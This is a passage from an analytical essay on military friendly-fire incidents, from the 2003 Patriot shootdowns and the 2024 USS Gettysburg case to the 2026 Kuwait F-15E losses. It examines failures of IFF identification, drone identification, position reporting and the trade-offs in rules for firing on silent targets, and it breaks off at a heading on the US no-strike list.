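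On 2 April a battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18C near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's findings. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and reported it to a command centre, which designated the jet's flight path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that it was at or near the missile's target. Each report made the operators "increasingly confident" in the others. Central Command did not explain how the operators had mistaken a jet for a much faster missile.

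In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley attributes the false ballistic-missile track to electromagnetic interference. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's study of its Patriot crews after the shootdowns. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, had earlier suggested that Patriot radars close to one another were picking up each other's signals, as MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) reported. If so, the second battery's report was poor confirmation of the first, because the same interference could have misled both.

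After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. The order let commanders review each target again and was a hard veto on every launch while it lasted. When the false track appeared, the officer in charge at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes the officer only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the order removed the last obstacle and the system fired.

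The Washington Post reported that the command centre had ordered the launch. But according to Central Command's summary, as quoted by NBC News, the centre ordered the battery "to launch status" and soldiers violated the procedures for obtaining that status. This wording fits Hawley's account better. An Army board later recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, and Central Command announced that it planned no punishments.

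According to Hawley, the interceptor's own radar searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found White's jet instead. If so, even a perfect transponder might not have saved him, because the software would have matched its reply to his jet's track, while the crew were firing at a separate, false one. The standby order could have prevented the launch only while the launchers stayed on standby.

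### What the Defense Science Board found

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. Hawley counts 11 engagements in all, two of which hit friendly aircraft. Ding's figure of three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements includes the F-16, although Patriot did not fire in that case.

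The board wrote that Mode 4 "performed very poorly" and that this was not very surprising, since it had done badly in many training exercises. The board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. The full report is classified and the public summary gives no failure rate, but the summary explains why even a low rate would be dangerous. With about 60 Patriot units and 41,000 flights, batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. In two million such encounters, an error that occurred once in a million would cause two shootdowns.

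The board also criticised the lack of shared information. There were no links or software for Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and Aegis ships to exchange their tracks routinely, although planners tended to assume that they did. A battery could be "very much alone", with a weak connection even to its own headquarters.

The board's third criticism was that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic. This made sense against a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days of war, crews faced nine ballistic missiles amid 41,000 friendly flights. The board recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support it.

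Ding doubts that better operators alone could have prevented the shootdowns, because operators had so little time and information to overrule the software. He places more of the blame on the Army and Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, for developing the system with little user testing until the design was almost finished. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the developers did not correct the fault and the Army did not cover it in operator training.

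Hawley had warned in 1992 about relying on the automatic mode. He argues that people are bad at watching a machine for hours and then stepping in within seconds, and that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. Operator control can still be useful despite these objections. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the authority to hold fire, and the British board thought a delay would probably have saved the aircraft. But the crew had been told to trust the screen and had no other source to check it against.

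### Remedies and their adoption

The British inquiry and the senior RAF commander who reviewed it made several recommendations, including:

- a challenge-and-response IFF check between every aircraft and a control authority after take-off;
- a cockpit warning for every way in which the Tornado's IFF could fail;
- further research into the reliability of that equipment;
- closer coordination between the staffs who planned and ran the use of airspace.

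There is no recorded reply from ZG710's transponder, which suggests that it had already failed by the time of the airborne check. If so, the check would probably have caught the fault. The warning would cover a failure later in the flight. The inquiry also wanted tighter classification criteria, but Patriot was an American system, and the only published recommendation on the criteria was that British liaison officers follow up on what the United States did.

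In May 2004 the Ministry of Defence said the recommendations were "currently being implemented", without saying which were complete. The Cove reports that a change to IFF checks came almost immediately in 2003, but describes it as a check before take-off. The NZ Herald reported that in 2007 a parliamentary committee criticised the ministry's "poor progress" on the wider problem of identifying friendly forces and blamed postponed programmes.

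The US Army told MIT Technology Review in 2005 that it was changing hardware, software and tactics. It did not say in that statement whether it had narrowed the criteria for classifying targets as anti-radiation missiles. The Defense Science Board had also called for safe corridors for returning aircraft and a repair to Mode 4, which NATO continued to approve until 2020.

The strictest remedy came during the war, after the second shootdown, when the US Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required specific approval for each engagement. Patriot did not fire again in that campaign. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a crew to get such approval, so the order effectively removed Patriot from combat. The order did no harm only because Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to stop. Similar restrictions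 were still in place in 2017.

By then the Army had added more oversight to engagement decisions and accepted that the system could be wrong. It taught trainees to question the software's classifications and gave them practice with incidents like those of 2003. But it had not substantially lengthened their training, and crews still moved to other jobs before becoming fully proficient. Hawley reported that the same kinds of incident still occurred in operational tests of new Patriot software, especially when events did not follow the script.

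## USS Gettysburg and the Super Hornets, December 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two American F/A-18F Super Hornets that were about to land on the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles launched by the Houthis, the Iranian-backed rebels in Yemen. One missile destroyed the first jet after its two crew had ejected, and the other narrowly missed the second. The IFF faults that Navy investigators recorded were aboard the ship, in the systems that process and display the replies, whereas the RAF Tornado lost in 2003 probably had a failed transponder.

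### The sequence

Air Force Times gives the most detailed timeline from the 152-page investigation, which the Navy released in redacted form in December 2025. The times appear to be in Universal Time, so the shots were fired shortly before midnight on 21 December.

The carrier launched its first strikes on Yemen at about 5 p.m. The Link 16 data link went down at about 6 p.m. and came back just after 9. The Houthis retaliated sooner than Gettysburg's crew expected. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* cites a US official as saying that the strike group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones around that time. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. This surprised Captain Justin Hodges, Gettysburg's commander, who called his superiors to raise concerns.

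While the jets were returning, a new watch took over in Gettysburg's combat information center, where the crew run the ship's air defence. The ship was also landing a helicopter, which meant reducing the coverage of its main radar, the SPY-1, until shortly before the shots, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The E-2D radar aircraft overhead had radar trouble. Some radio messages went unacknowledged, and observers on Gettysburg believed that every friendly aircraft had landed. The ship's displays showed the two Super Hornets as unknown.

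Between 11.25 and 11.26 p.m., Gettysburg launched two SM-2 surface-to-air missiles. The crew of the first jet, which had been refuelling other aircraft, saw the launch and assumed that the missile was chasing a drone. They ejected when the missile turned towards them.

The second jet was about a minute behind. Its crew saw the explosion, then a second missile correcting its course towards them. The pilot lit the afterburners and kept a hand on the ejection handle. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the missile's motor burned out and that it passed about 100 feet from the jet before falling into the sea. Gettysburg's crew also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

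At 11.25 the strike group's legal officer noticed "blue tracks", the marking for friendly forces, on an object previously identified as an enemy missile. Then someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who could have halted the engagement, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The two launches were so close together that only an immediate order could have prevented the second, but a later order could still have protected the third jet.

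### How a ship can lose a valid reply

Several sailors on watch told investigators that Gettysburg had frequent IFF problems. TWZ quotes their list of intermittent faults: "stale IFF video", Mode 5 video that did not display, IFF that did not correlate with the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), and "spiral tracks". Investigators also found repeated losses of Link 16. Any of these problems could prevent the person deciding whether to fire from knowing that an aircraft was friendly.

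In radar, "video" means the received signals as shown on an operator's display. If the video is stale, the display still shows old replies after the aircraft has moved. A jet flying at 130 metres a second, a plausible speed near a carrier, covers 1.3 kilometres in ten seconds. The operator may then see a friendly mark over empty sea and an unmarked object closer to the ship, even though the aircraft replied correctly.

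If Mode 5 video does not display at all, the operator sees the same thing as when an enemy missile does not reply to the challenge, even if the aircraft's transponder sent a valid reply and the ship's antenna received it.

Matching replies to tracks, called correlation, is harder with CEC because one ship may receive the reply while the shared track combines data from radars on other ships and aircraft. A common method is to draw a zone, called a gate, around the track's expected position and accept any reply that falls inside it.

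Suppose the gate has a radius of 500 metres and the jet again flies at 130 metres a second. If the software places the reply where the jet was two seconds ago, the error is 260 metres and the match succeeds. With a five-second delay, the error is 650 metres and the track stays unknown, although the ship holds a valid reply. Widening the gate to a kilometre would fix that, but the software might then attach the reply to a missile passing near the jet. Radar alignment errors have the same effect as delays. The Pentagon's testers had already reported delays and errors in CEC's identification data after the 2011 trial.

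A reply attached to the wrong track can also make an innocent aircraft look hostile. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes associated a military IFF reply with the airliner Iran Air Flight 655 and shot it down. The reply had most likely come from an F-14 fighter, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*.

The term "spiral tracks" suggests that the position calculated from IFF replies curled away from the aircraft's real path. If so, the friendly identity would have been attached to a false track while the radar followed the real jet as a separate, unidentified object.

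Link 16 should have provided a second way to recognise the jets. Each aircraft on the network regularly sends a Precise Participant Location and Identification (PPLI) message, which gives its position and identity without needing an IFF challenge. This identification fails if the network is down, the aircraft is not transmitting or the ship's software does not process the message. The three-hour outage had ended more than two hours before the shots, so it cannot by itself explain the missing identities. But investigators found "numerous losses" of Link 16 in the preceding days and hours, and in their conclusions they listed a PPLI fault among the ship's deficiencies.

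### Why the firing block did not work

Aegis, the ship's combat system, should have imposed a hard veto on firing at friendly aircraft. Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, writes in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that the system automatically sends a Mode 5 challenge before any missile shot and will not fire at a target that returns a positive Mode 5 reply. Eyer wrote in early 2025, before the Navy released its findings, and relied partly on unnamed sources. His account agrees with the investigation on the IFF faults and the reduced radar coverage, but some of its details are supported only by his word.

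If the block works as Eyer describes, it failed for two different aircraft within about a minute. Dead transponders are an unlikely explanation. If 2 percent of friendly aircraft had a dead transponder, and the failures were independent, the chance that both jets had one would be one in 2,500. Eyer also reports that at least one operator on Gettysburg had received a positive reply from the first jet earlier that night. A fault on the ship could affect the identification of both jets at once.

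He says the ship then reduced its radar coverage for the helicopter. When the radar picked up the jet again, someone labelled it a "Vampire", the Navy's term for an incoming hostile missile. This points to a weakness in how combat systems store identities. A friend label belongs to a track, and if the radar loses the track, the next detection starts a new one. Unless the software or an operator connects the two, the aircraft must be identified again, and a missed reply at that moment matters much more than one in the middle of a long, unbroken track.

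Eyer traces the missing data to Command and Decision, the Aegis program that handles identification. An upgrade had made Gettysburg's version of Aegis one of the most modern in service, according to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*. But Eyer says the Navy rushed the program to the ship and did not tell the crew about known faults. Three kinds of message sometimes got stuck in the program: Mode 5 replies, PPLI messages and reports from the electronic warfare operators, who can recognise an aircraft by its radar emissions.

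Those three sources are largely independent in the air. A jet with a dead transponder can still send its position over Link 16, and a jet sending neither signal may still have its radar on. But if all three sources pass through the same faulty program, they can disappear together in a common-cause failure. A fourth source would not help if its messages went through that program too. CEC might have provided a separate route, but Eyer says it was down that night and that the ship had not reported the outage.

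### A check that fails silently

Some of the crew knew that the IFF system was faulty, but the new watch on duty during the shootdown did not, according to The Washington Times (2025). TWZ reports that the crew had not properly reported such failures up the chain of command. Early in the deployment, the Navy had already identified "significant degradation" in the systems Gettysburg used to share data with other forces, including for identification, according to a Business Insider report republished by Ubirata Online.

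When an IFF check fails without warning, the crew sees the same thing as when it finds no friend, so they will overestimate the chance that a track with no reply is hostile. Suppose there are 100 tracks near a carrier, of which 90 are friends and 10 are enemy missiles, and a working IFF system displays replies from 81 of the friends. About half of the 19 silent tracks are then missiles. If the display stops showing replies, all 100 tracks are silent and only a tenth of them are missiles. A crew that does not know about the fault will still treat each silent track as having about an even chance of being a missile.

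In this example, an alert crew might notice that no aircraft were replying. Gettysburg's faults were intermittent, so some replies probably still came through. Its crew also mistakenly believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed, so they would not have expected replies, which made the IFF fault harder to notice. The lack of replies in turn seemed to confirm their belief.

The rules in force that night made a missing IFF reply even more dangerous. Eyer says that the strike group was under "Air Warning Red", meaning an attack was under way, and that its ships were to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly". Without a reply, the crew's attack could therefore go ahead by default, much as under Patriot's "weapons free" setting. Under such a rule, an IFF fault moves every affected friend into the group that the crew may attack.

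A better display would distinguish between a valid reply, no reply and a check that is not working. The Stinger gunner's beeps already do something like this. On a ship, the software could regularly challenge a transponder known to be working, such as the carrier's, and confirm that the reply appears on the right track at the firing officer's console. Testing only the interrogator would miss most of the faults on Gettysburg. The test would also have to check the reply's age, since an old mark could otherwise be mistaken for a current one.

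The identification check is best tested just before firing, since a test at the start of each watch would not be enough. Defense Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) cites an account of the investigation in which the ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average. If this second-hand figure is roughly right, they failed about every two hours and ten minutes.

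Commanders would still have to decide what happens when the test fails. A ship that held fire after every IFF fault would be easy to sink. A more practical rule would require confirmation from another source, such as the carrier's air controllers, before firing at anything where friendly jets are landing. An enemy missile might get through while the crew waited, but they would know they were taking that risk to avoid shooting down a friendly jet.

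### The decision to fire

The investigators concluded that the decision to fire was wrong on the "totality of information available" to Hodges, and they did not accept the IFF fault as a sufficient excuse. Hodges had low situational awareness, and his team could not help him regain it. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the finding that the decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and that people at several levels could have stopped it. Sailors across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. The investigators also found that the strike group's admiral should have stopped the second shot.

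Some of that information was on Gettysburg. Eyer says an electronic warfare operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions but reported this only by pressing a button, not aloud, and the report got stuck in the computer. On the carrier, at least one person announced over the air-defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but did not repeat it forcefully enough for anyone to act. The Navy calls the missing behaviour "forceful backup", which means speaking up about a colleague's mistake and insisting until someone responds. TWZ reports that the crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

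Gettysburg's crew had little chance to practise with the strike group they were defending. The ship had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown, and had rejoined it in the Red Sea about three days before the incident. Before the deployment, the Navy had cut a ten-day joint exercise at sea to two days because it was short of refuelling ships, according to The Aviationist. Gettysburg took no part in planning the strikes, and members of its watch team did not understand when they would happen or how the jets would return. The air wing had written an air-defence briefing, but it did not reach every unit.

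These failures mattered most once the IFF stopped working properly. A crew who knew the return plan would have had reason to question a missile track approaching the carrier along the route its jets were using. The Maritime Executive's *USN Incident Reports on Truman's Deployment Cite Preventable Errors* (2025) reports that investigators criticised people up and down the chain of command for relying on technology instead of judgment. The criticism is fair, but people naturally rely on a display that gives no sign of a fault.

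The Navy's public summary gives too little weight to the equipment. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists the causes as a lack of joint training, forceful backup and cohesion, and does not mention IFF or Link 16. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, although it reports the IFF malfunction in the same article. But the investigators' conclusion, as quoted by TWZ, includes the "deficient condition" of both IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances behind the decision to fire. A working Mode 5 block would probably have stopped both launches without anyone having to speak up.

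Hodges left the ship about a month after the shootdown, at the end of what The Washington Times describes as a standard two-year tour. The Navy says it took action against those involved but has not published the details. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who signed off on the investigation, wrote that he had failed to assess the combined risk from the strike group's equipment and its lack of proficiency.

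### Repairs

The problem with sharing IFF data extended beyond Gettysburg. A Navy surface warfare officer told reporters in December 2025 that it was "not just a cruiser issue" and that the Navy had found it "across the board". More than 30 Navy surface warships had fought in the region. Other ships may therefore have faced missile attacks with the same weakness in their checks and avoided shooting down a friendly aircraft through better procedures or luck.

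By then the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, slightly less than the price of the lost jet, which Business Insider put at about $60 million. The money covered several faults, and officials did not say how much went on IFF. They said the software work was still under way. The Navy also started 15 training initiatives through its surface warfare development centre, and the admiral who oversaw the investigation recommended sending the report to dozens of units.

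The Navy does not appear to have published test results since then showing whether Mode 5 replies now reach the firing display reliably. On 4 December 2026 the pilot of an American F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to the US Central Command statement in CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*. Central Command has not linked that loss to the faults found on Gettysburg.

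## Kuwait 2026 and friendly forces that do not answer

On the morning of 2 March 2026, the third day of the war with Iran and just over 14 months after the Gettysburg incident, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E Strike Eagles over Kuwait in another case of friendly fire. All six crew members ejected safely. Neither country appears to have published a finding on IFF, so it is not known whether anyone sent the jets a challenge or whether they answered one. The jets at least carried transponders, but most small drones, vehicles and soldiers do not, and a rule that treats a missing reply as suspicious puts all of them at risk.

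### What is known about the three F-15Es

US Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down the three jets at 7.03 a.m. local time on 2 March (11.03 p.m. US Eastern Time on 1 March), during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. Kuwait acknowledged the incident. In October, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) still relied on that statement and gave no cause for the mistake. It lists only one other F-15E destroyed in the war, over Iran, so friendly fire accounted for three of the four F-15E losses.

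Early rumours blamed a ground-based missile battery. On 3 March the Wall Street Journal, citing three people familiar with initial reports, said that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles soon after several Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace. Rogoway (2026), writing for TWZ the same day, could not confirm this but thought it fitted the damage to one of the jets. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* also reports that sources told Air & Space Forces Magazine at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. Central Command declined to comment during the investigation. Its statement is consistent with these reports, since a country's air defences can include its fighters.

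Videos of the incident offer some support for the fighter account. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) describes one F-15E flying straight and level until a fairly small explosion hits it. That would fit a heat-seeking Sidewinder missile, whose warhead weighs about 9 kg, compared with 20 to 40 kg for the warheads of the radar-guided missiles an F/A-18 might carry. The F-15E has no sensor to detect an approaching heat-seeking missile, so its crew may have had no chance to dodge or to radio that they were friendly.

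Another video, which appeared on 6 March, suggests if genuine that the Kuwaiti pilot fired from close enough to see what he was shooting at. A former F/A-18 pilot quoted in TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) could imagine one accidental launch but not three. He wondered whether a ground controller had led the pilot to expect an enemy, though he found even that barely plausible. The three launches may be weaker evidence against a mistake than he suggests, because if the F-15Es were flying together, the pilot could have misidentified them all at once. TWZ and The Aviationist both mention the possibility of a deliberate attack, but their only evidence of intent is the short range and the repeated shots.

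Iran's version came in an interview that state television broadcast on 17 June, in which three men who said they were Iranian pilots described bombing Camp Buehring, a US Army base in northern Kuwait, with two F-5 fighters. They said the raid caused so much confusion that a Kuwaiti fighter shot down the F-15Es. Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, notes that the men hid their faces and wore no insignia. He also calls the Wall Street Journal's report of a single Kuwaiti fighter uncorroborated.

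The Iranian pilots had an obvious reason to claim credit. They also said they had flown below 50 feet in radio silence, so they had little way of knowing why a Kuwaiti pilot had fired. But Central Command had already mentioned attacks by Iranian aircraft, and a raid by crewed jets would make the mistake easier to understand, because at close range an F-15E looks much more like another fighter than like a propeller-driven drone.

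### Where the IFF check could have failed

New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) favoured the explanation that a Patriot battery was responsible, which most of the other reporting contradicts. But it raised the useful question of whether all three jets had failed to reply or the Kuwaiti side had failed to recognise their replies.

Three separate transponder failures are even less likely than two would have been near USS Gettysburg. A shared fault is more plausible. Ground crews might have loaded the same wrong key into all three jets, or one faulty interrogator might have missed every reply. The jets may also have replied correctly and the pilot fired anyway.

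Or the pilot may never have challenged them. The Aviationist explains that a fighter's IFF automatically interrogates a target when the radar detects it. The former F/A-18 pilot told TWZ that the radar normally directs a Sidewinder to its target, but that a pilot can also point the aircraft and shoot. Such a shot could bypass the IFF check.

His description of a normal shot is also worrying because it includes no step at which the aircraft waits for an IFF reply or blocks a shot at a friend. The cockpit display signals the pilot to shoot once the target is within the missile's reach, and the missile launches when the pilot presses the trigger. If he left nothing out, a friendly reply on that aircraft is at most a warning. Better transponders on the F-15Es would not have stopped a pilot who ignored the warning or never saw it.

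### How allies fail to recognise each other

No published source attributes the Kuwait shootdowns to a particular identification fault. The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E* (2026) lists several unknowns, including which IFF modes were in use, whether the aircraft shared the Link 16 data link (unlikely, according to the article) and how closely Kuwait's air defences worked with the coalition's. A mismatch or gap in any of these can prevent allies from identifying each other, even when all their equipment works.

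Two aircraft need a common IFF mode and, if that mode is encrypted, matching keys. Even the older unencrypted modes work only if both sides know which code to use in which area.

In 1994, the pilots of two US Air Force F-15s destroyed a pair of Army Black Hawks in the no-fly zone over northern Iraq. None of the 26 people on the helicopters survived. The pilots' IFF interrogations failed, and they then mistook the helicopters for Iraqi Mi-24 gunships by eye, according to EurAsian Times. One cause of the IFF failure was that the helicopters were using the Mode 1 code for flights outside the no-fly zone, while the fighters were checking for the code used inside it. Allies who receive their codes and daily orders from different headquarters have more chances to make the same mistake.

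The Aviationist notes that Western air forces normally require a pilot to identify an aircraft by eye if other methods fail. This backup is useful because it does not depend on a radio, but it is not fully independent of the IFF check. A pilot who has just received no IFF reply, or whose controller has announced an enemy raid, approaches the aircraft already expecting an enemy.

A shared air picture can correct that expectation. The air tasking order, a daily schedule of who is flying and why, gives everyone a starting point, but aircraft change course, come home early or take on new tasks. A live data link shows those changes only to the forces connected to it. A controller in one country's headquarters may know exactly where three friendly jets are and still have no direct line to the other country's pilot. The Aviationist says coalitions coordinate worst in the first days of a war and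 cites Libya in 2011 as an earlier example.

The rules of engagement determine how dangerous these gaps are. Under a rule like Patriot's "weapons tight", a missing reply should only cause delay, but under "weapons free" it can get a friend killed. Kuwait's rules that morning are not public, but its pilots faced a real threat. That same week, a Qatari F-15 shot down two Iranian bombers on their way to attack Al Udeid air base.

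Forces under a single national command also make such mistakes, as apparently happened with the F-16 lost near the Strait of Hormuz. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, quotes Central Command as saying that the incident followed several Iranian drone and missile launches towards shipping and American forces. It is unclear whether anything hit the F-16 before the pilot ejected. Pitas and Lang (2026), in *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*, describe the assessment as preliminary, and it does not mention IFF.

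### Small drones

In Ukraine, both armies fly huge numbers of small, cheap drones, often the same commercial models. A soldier who hears one overhead may have a few seconds to decide whether to shoot, and usually has no way to challenge it for identification. Ukrainian drone crews have often complained that their own side shoots at their drones or jams them. These losses are hard to count because a pilot whose video cuts out may not know which army's jammer was responsible.

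A hard veto is particularly difficult to apply to jamming. A missile crew can spare one aircraft that sends a valid reply and still fire at the next, but a jammer disrupts every drone within range that uses the affected frequencies. Its operator can spare a friendly drone only by switching the jammer off, changing its frequencies or pointing it elsewhere. While the jammer is off, enemy drones can get through too. The jamming may also mask the friendly drone's IFF reply. A more practical approach is to agree in advance on times and frequencies for friendly flights, though this works only if the drone crew and the jammer's operator are in contact.

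A small IFF beacon could help protect a friendly drone from rifles and interceptor drones, whose users choose one target at a time. The beacon would have to be light, cheap and designed with capture in mind, because many of these drones come down near or behind enemy lines. If every drone in a brigade carried the same key, an enemy who extracted it from one wreck could disguise other drones as friendly until the key changed. Giving each drone its own key would limit the damage, but every interrogator would then need an up-to-date list of lost keys. Infantry would also need interrogators, because a beacon can't protect a drone from a soldier who has no receiver.

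Shared flight plans are cheaper than coded replies because they need no new hardware on the drone. If each crew enters its route and take-off time on a common digital map, an air-defence team can check the map before firing. The protection is weaker than a coded reply because an enemy drone may fly the same route and a friendly one may drift off it. It also depends on crews entering every flight, including urgent ones.

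Different agencies can fail to share such information even in peacetime. In February 2026 the US military used a laser near Fort Hancock, Texas, to bring down a drone it considered threatening. Members of Congress said the drone belonged to US Customs and Border Protection and blamed poor coordination. With so few aircraft involved, a phone call or a shared flight log might have saved it.

### Troops and vehicles

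Armies mostly protect vehicles from friendly fire by reporting their positions, without any challenge and reply. In Blue Force Tracking, the best-known US system, a satellite-navigation receiver finds the vehicle's location and a terminal sends it over a satellite or radio network. Other units see the vehicle as a blue symbol on a digital map. Software could use these reports as a hard veto by refusing any aim point within a set distance of a reported friendly position.

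The main weakness is that vehicles move between reports. At 50 km/h, a vehicle covers about 14 metres a second. If it can drive in any direction, the area in which it might be grows with the square of the time since its last report:

| Age of last report | Distance travelled | Area where the vehicle could be |
|---|---:|---:|
| 30 seconds | 0.42 km | 0.5 km² |
| 1 minute | 0.83 km | 2.2 km² |
| 2 minutes | 1.67 km | 8.7 km² |
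| 5 minutes | 4.17 km | 55 km² |

Suppose the software refuses aim points within 500 metres of the vehicle's last reported position. The vehicle can leave that circle in 36 seconds, and the software would then accept an aim point directly on top of it. If the report were five minutes old, the circle would need a radius of more than four kilometres. A circle that large would wrongly veto air support for troops fighting an enemy a few hundred metres away, when they most need help.

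A better rule would let the circle grow with the age of the report and shrink when a new one arrives. Vehicles could also send a report whenever they had moved a certain distance, say 100 metres. Silence would then mean either that the vehicle had hardly moved or that its terminal had failed, and the system could tell these apart only if vehicles also sent regular messages while parked. Network delays add to the age of every report, so the software should measure age from when the vehicle determined its position, not from when the message arrived.

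Even with perfect position reports, friendly forces may be present where the map shows none. Infantry may leave their vehicle and walk a kilometre while its symbol stays where they parked. Local allies may have no terminals. A pilot can check the symbols only if the aircraft receives them or a controller on the ground passes them on. Position reports are good grounds for refusing a strike near a known friend, but they cannot show that a strike elsewhere is safe.

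### The price of each default

When an unidentified object does not answer, holding fire lets some attackers through, and firing exposes every friend who cannot answer. The better choice depends on how likely the object is to be hostile and how much harm each mistake would do. Let p be the probability that it is hostile, H the harm that stopping an attacker would prevent, and F the harm from hitting a friend. If the weapon is equally likely to hit either, firing does more good than harm on average when

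p × H > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + H).

Suppose that missing a hostile quadcopter over a trench does 20 times as much harm as shooting down a friendly one, because quadcopters are cheap. Firing is then worthwhile if the drone has more than about a 5 percent chance of being hostile. Now suppose that a silent aircraft might be a friendly jet with two people aboard, and that shooting down a friend would be four times as bad as missing an attacker. The threshold rises to 80 percent. These weights are invented, and they leave out indirect harms, such as an ally that stops sending aircraft. But they show why soldiers might reasonably shoot at every unknown quadcopter while an air-defence crew holds fire on unknown jets.

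Giving IFF to only part of a force can make the rest less safe. Suppose 40 friendly and 20 hostile aircraft approach a base, and none can answer a challenge. The defending crew fires only when an aircraft is at least 80 percent likely to be hostile. Only a third are hostile, so the crew holds fire. It shoots down no friendly aircraft, but all the attackers get through. Now suppose 36 of the friendly aircraft carry IFF that always works. Of the 24 aircraft that remain silent, 20 are hostile, or 83 percent, so the crew fires. It can stop the attackers, but it also fires on the four friendly aircraft without IFF. Those left without IFF are likely to be allies and smaller units, who had no say in the change.

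With cheap drones and the 5 percent threshold, equipping only some of the friendly drones is clearly better than equipping none. The soldiers would shoot at every silent drone either way, but equipping 36 of the 40 friendly ones would cut the number at risk from 40 to four.

Troops at Tower 22, a small US base in Jordan, did not react to an attack drone that killed three American soldiers and wounded more than 70 people on 28 January 2024. The Associated Press' early report *Enemy drone that killed American troops in Jordan was mistaken* (2024) cited two officials who said troops might have confused it with a US drone returning to the base. The later Army investigation, which The Washington Post (2025) obtained, describes inattention more than mistaken identity. The unknown object appeared on radar at about 5.31 a.m., while the watch team and its surveillance camera were following the American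 drone as it came in to land. Nobody assessed the object as a threat, and it exploded four minutes later. Some troops said they had seen only two objects, which they took for birds or thought were too far away to matter.

Firing by default would have made little difference at Tower 22, because the base had only electronic defences against drones. Army headquarters for the region had refused its request for a system that could shoot them down. But the watch team could have told everyone to take cover. A false alarm would have woken 350 people but would not have endangered the returning American drone. Crews can therefore sound an alarm or turn a camera towards an unknown object on much weaker evidence than they need to fire. An enlisted leader was in charge of the night shift instead of an officer, and the investigators found that the crew "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions".

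Neither default helps if the defenders never detect the attacker. In the same war, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait. Rogoway links it to the wave of drones that was entering Kuwaiti airspace when the F-15Es went down. *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that an Army review found US radar had not detected the drone. Looser rules for firing at silent aircraft would therefore not have saved the soldiers.

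## The US no-strike list and the Kunduz hospital attack

Unlike an aircraft, a hospital cannot answer a radio challenge, so its protection from an American attack depends on whether it is on the US no-strike list and whether the people planning the attack check the list. The trauma hospital in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, was on the list when an American gunship fired on it for about half an hour on 3 October 2015.

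The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior officers in the US armed forces, set the rules for the list in an instruction. Two versions are public: *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) and a 2015 revision with the same title. The US Department of Defense (DOD) released the 2009 version in May 2011, and the American Civil Liberties Union put it online. The opening pages of the 2015 version still carry the words "not approved for public release". The Joint Staff has since replaced that version. Later military publications cite a version C from 2018 and then a version D, which appears to be the one in force. Neither seems to be public, so some of the 2015 rules may have changed without outsiders knowing.

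### How a hospital gets onto the list

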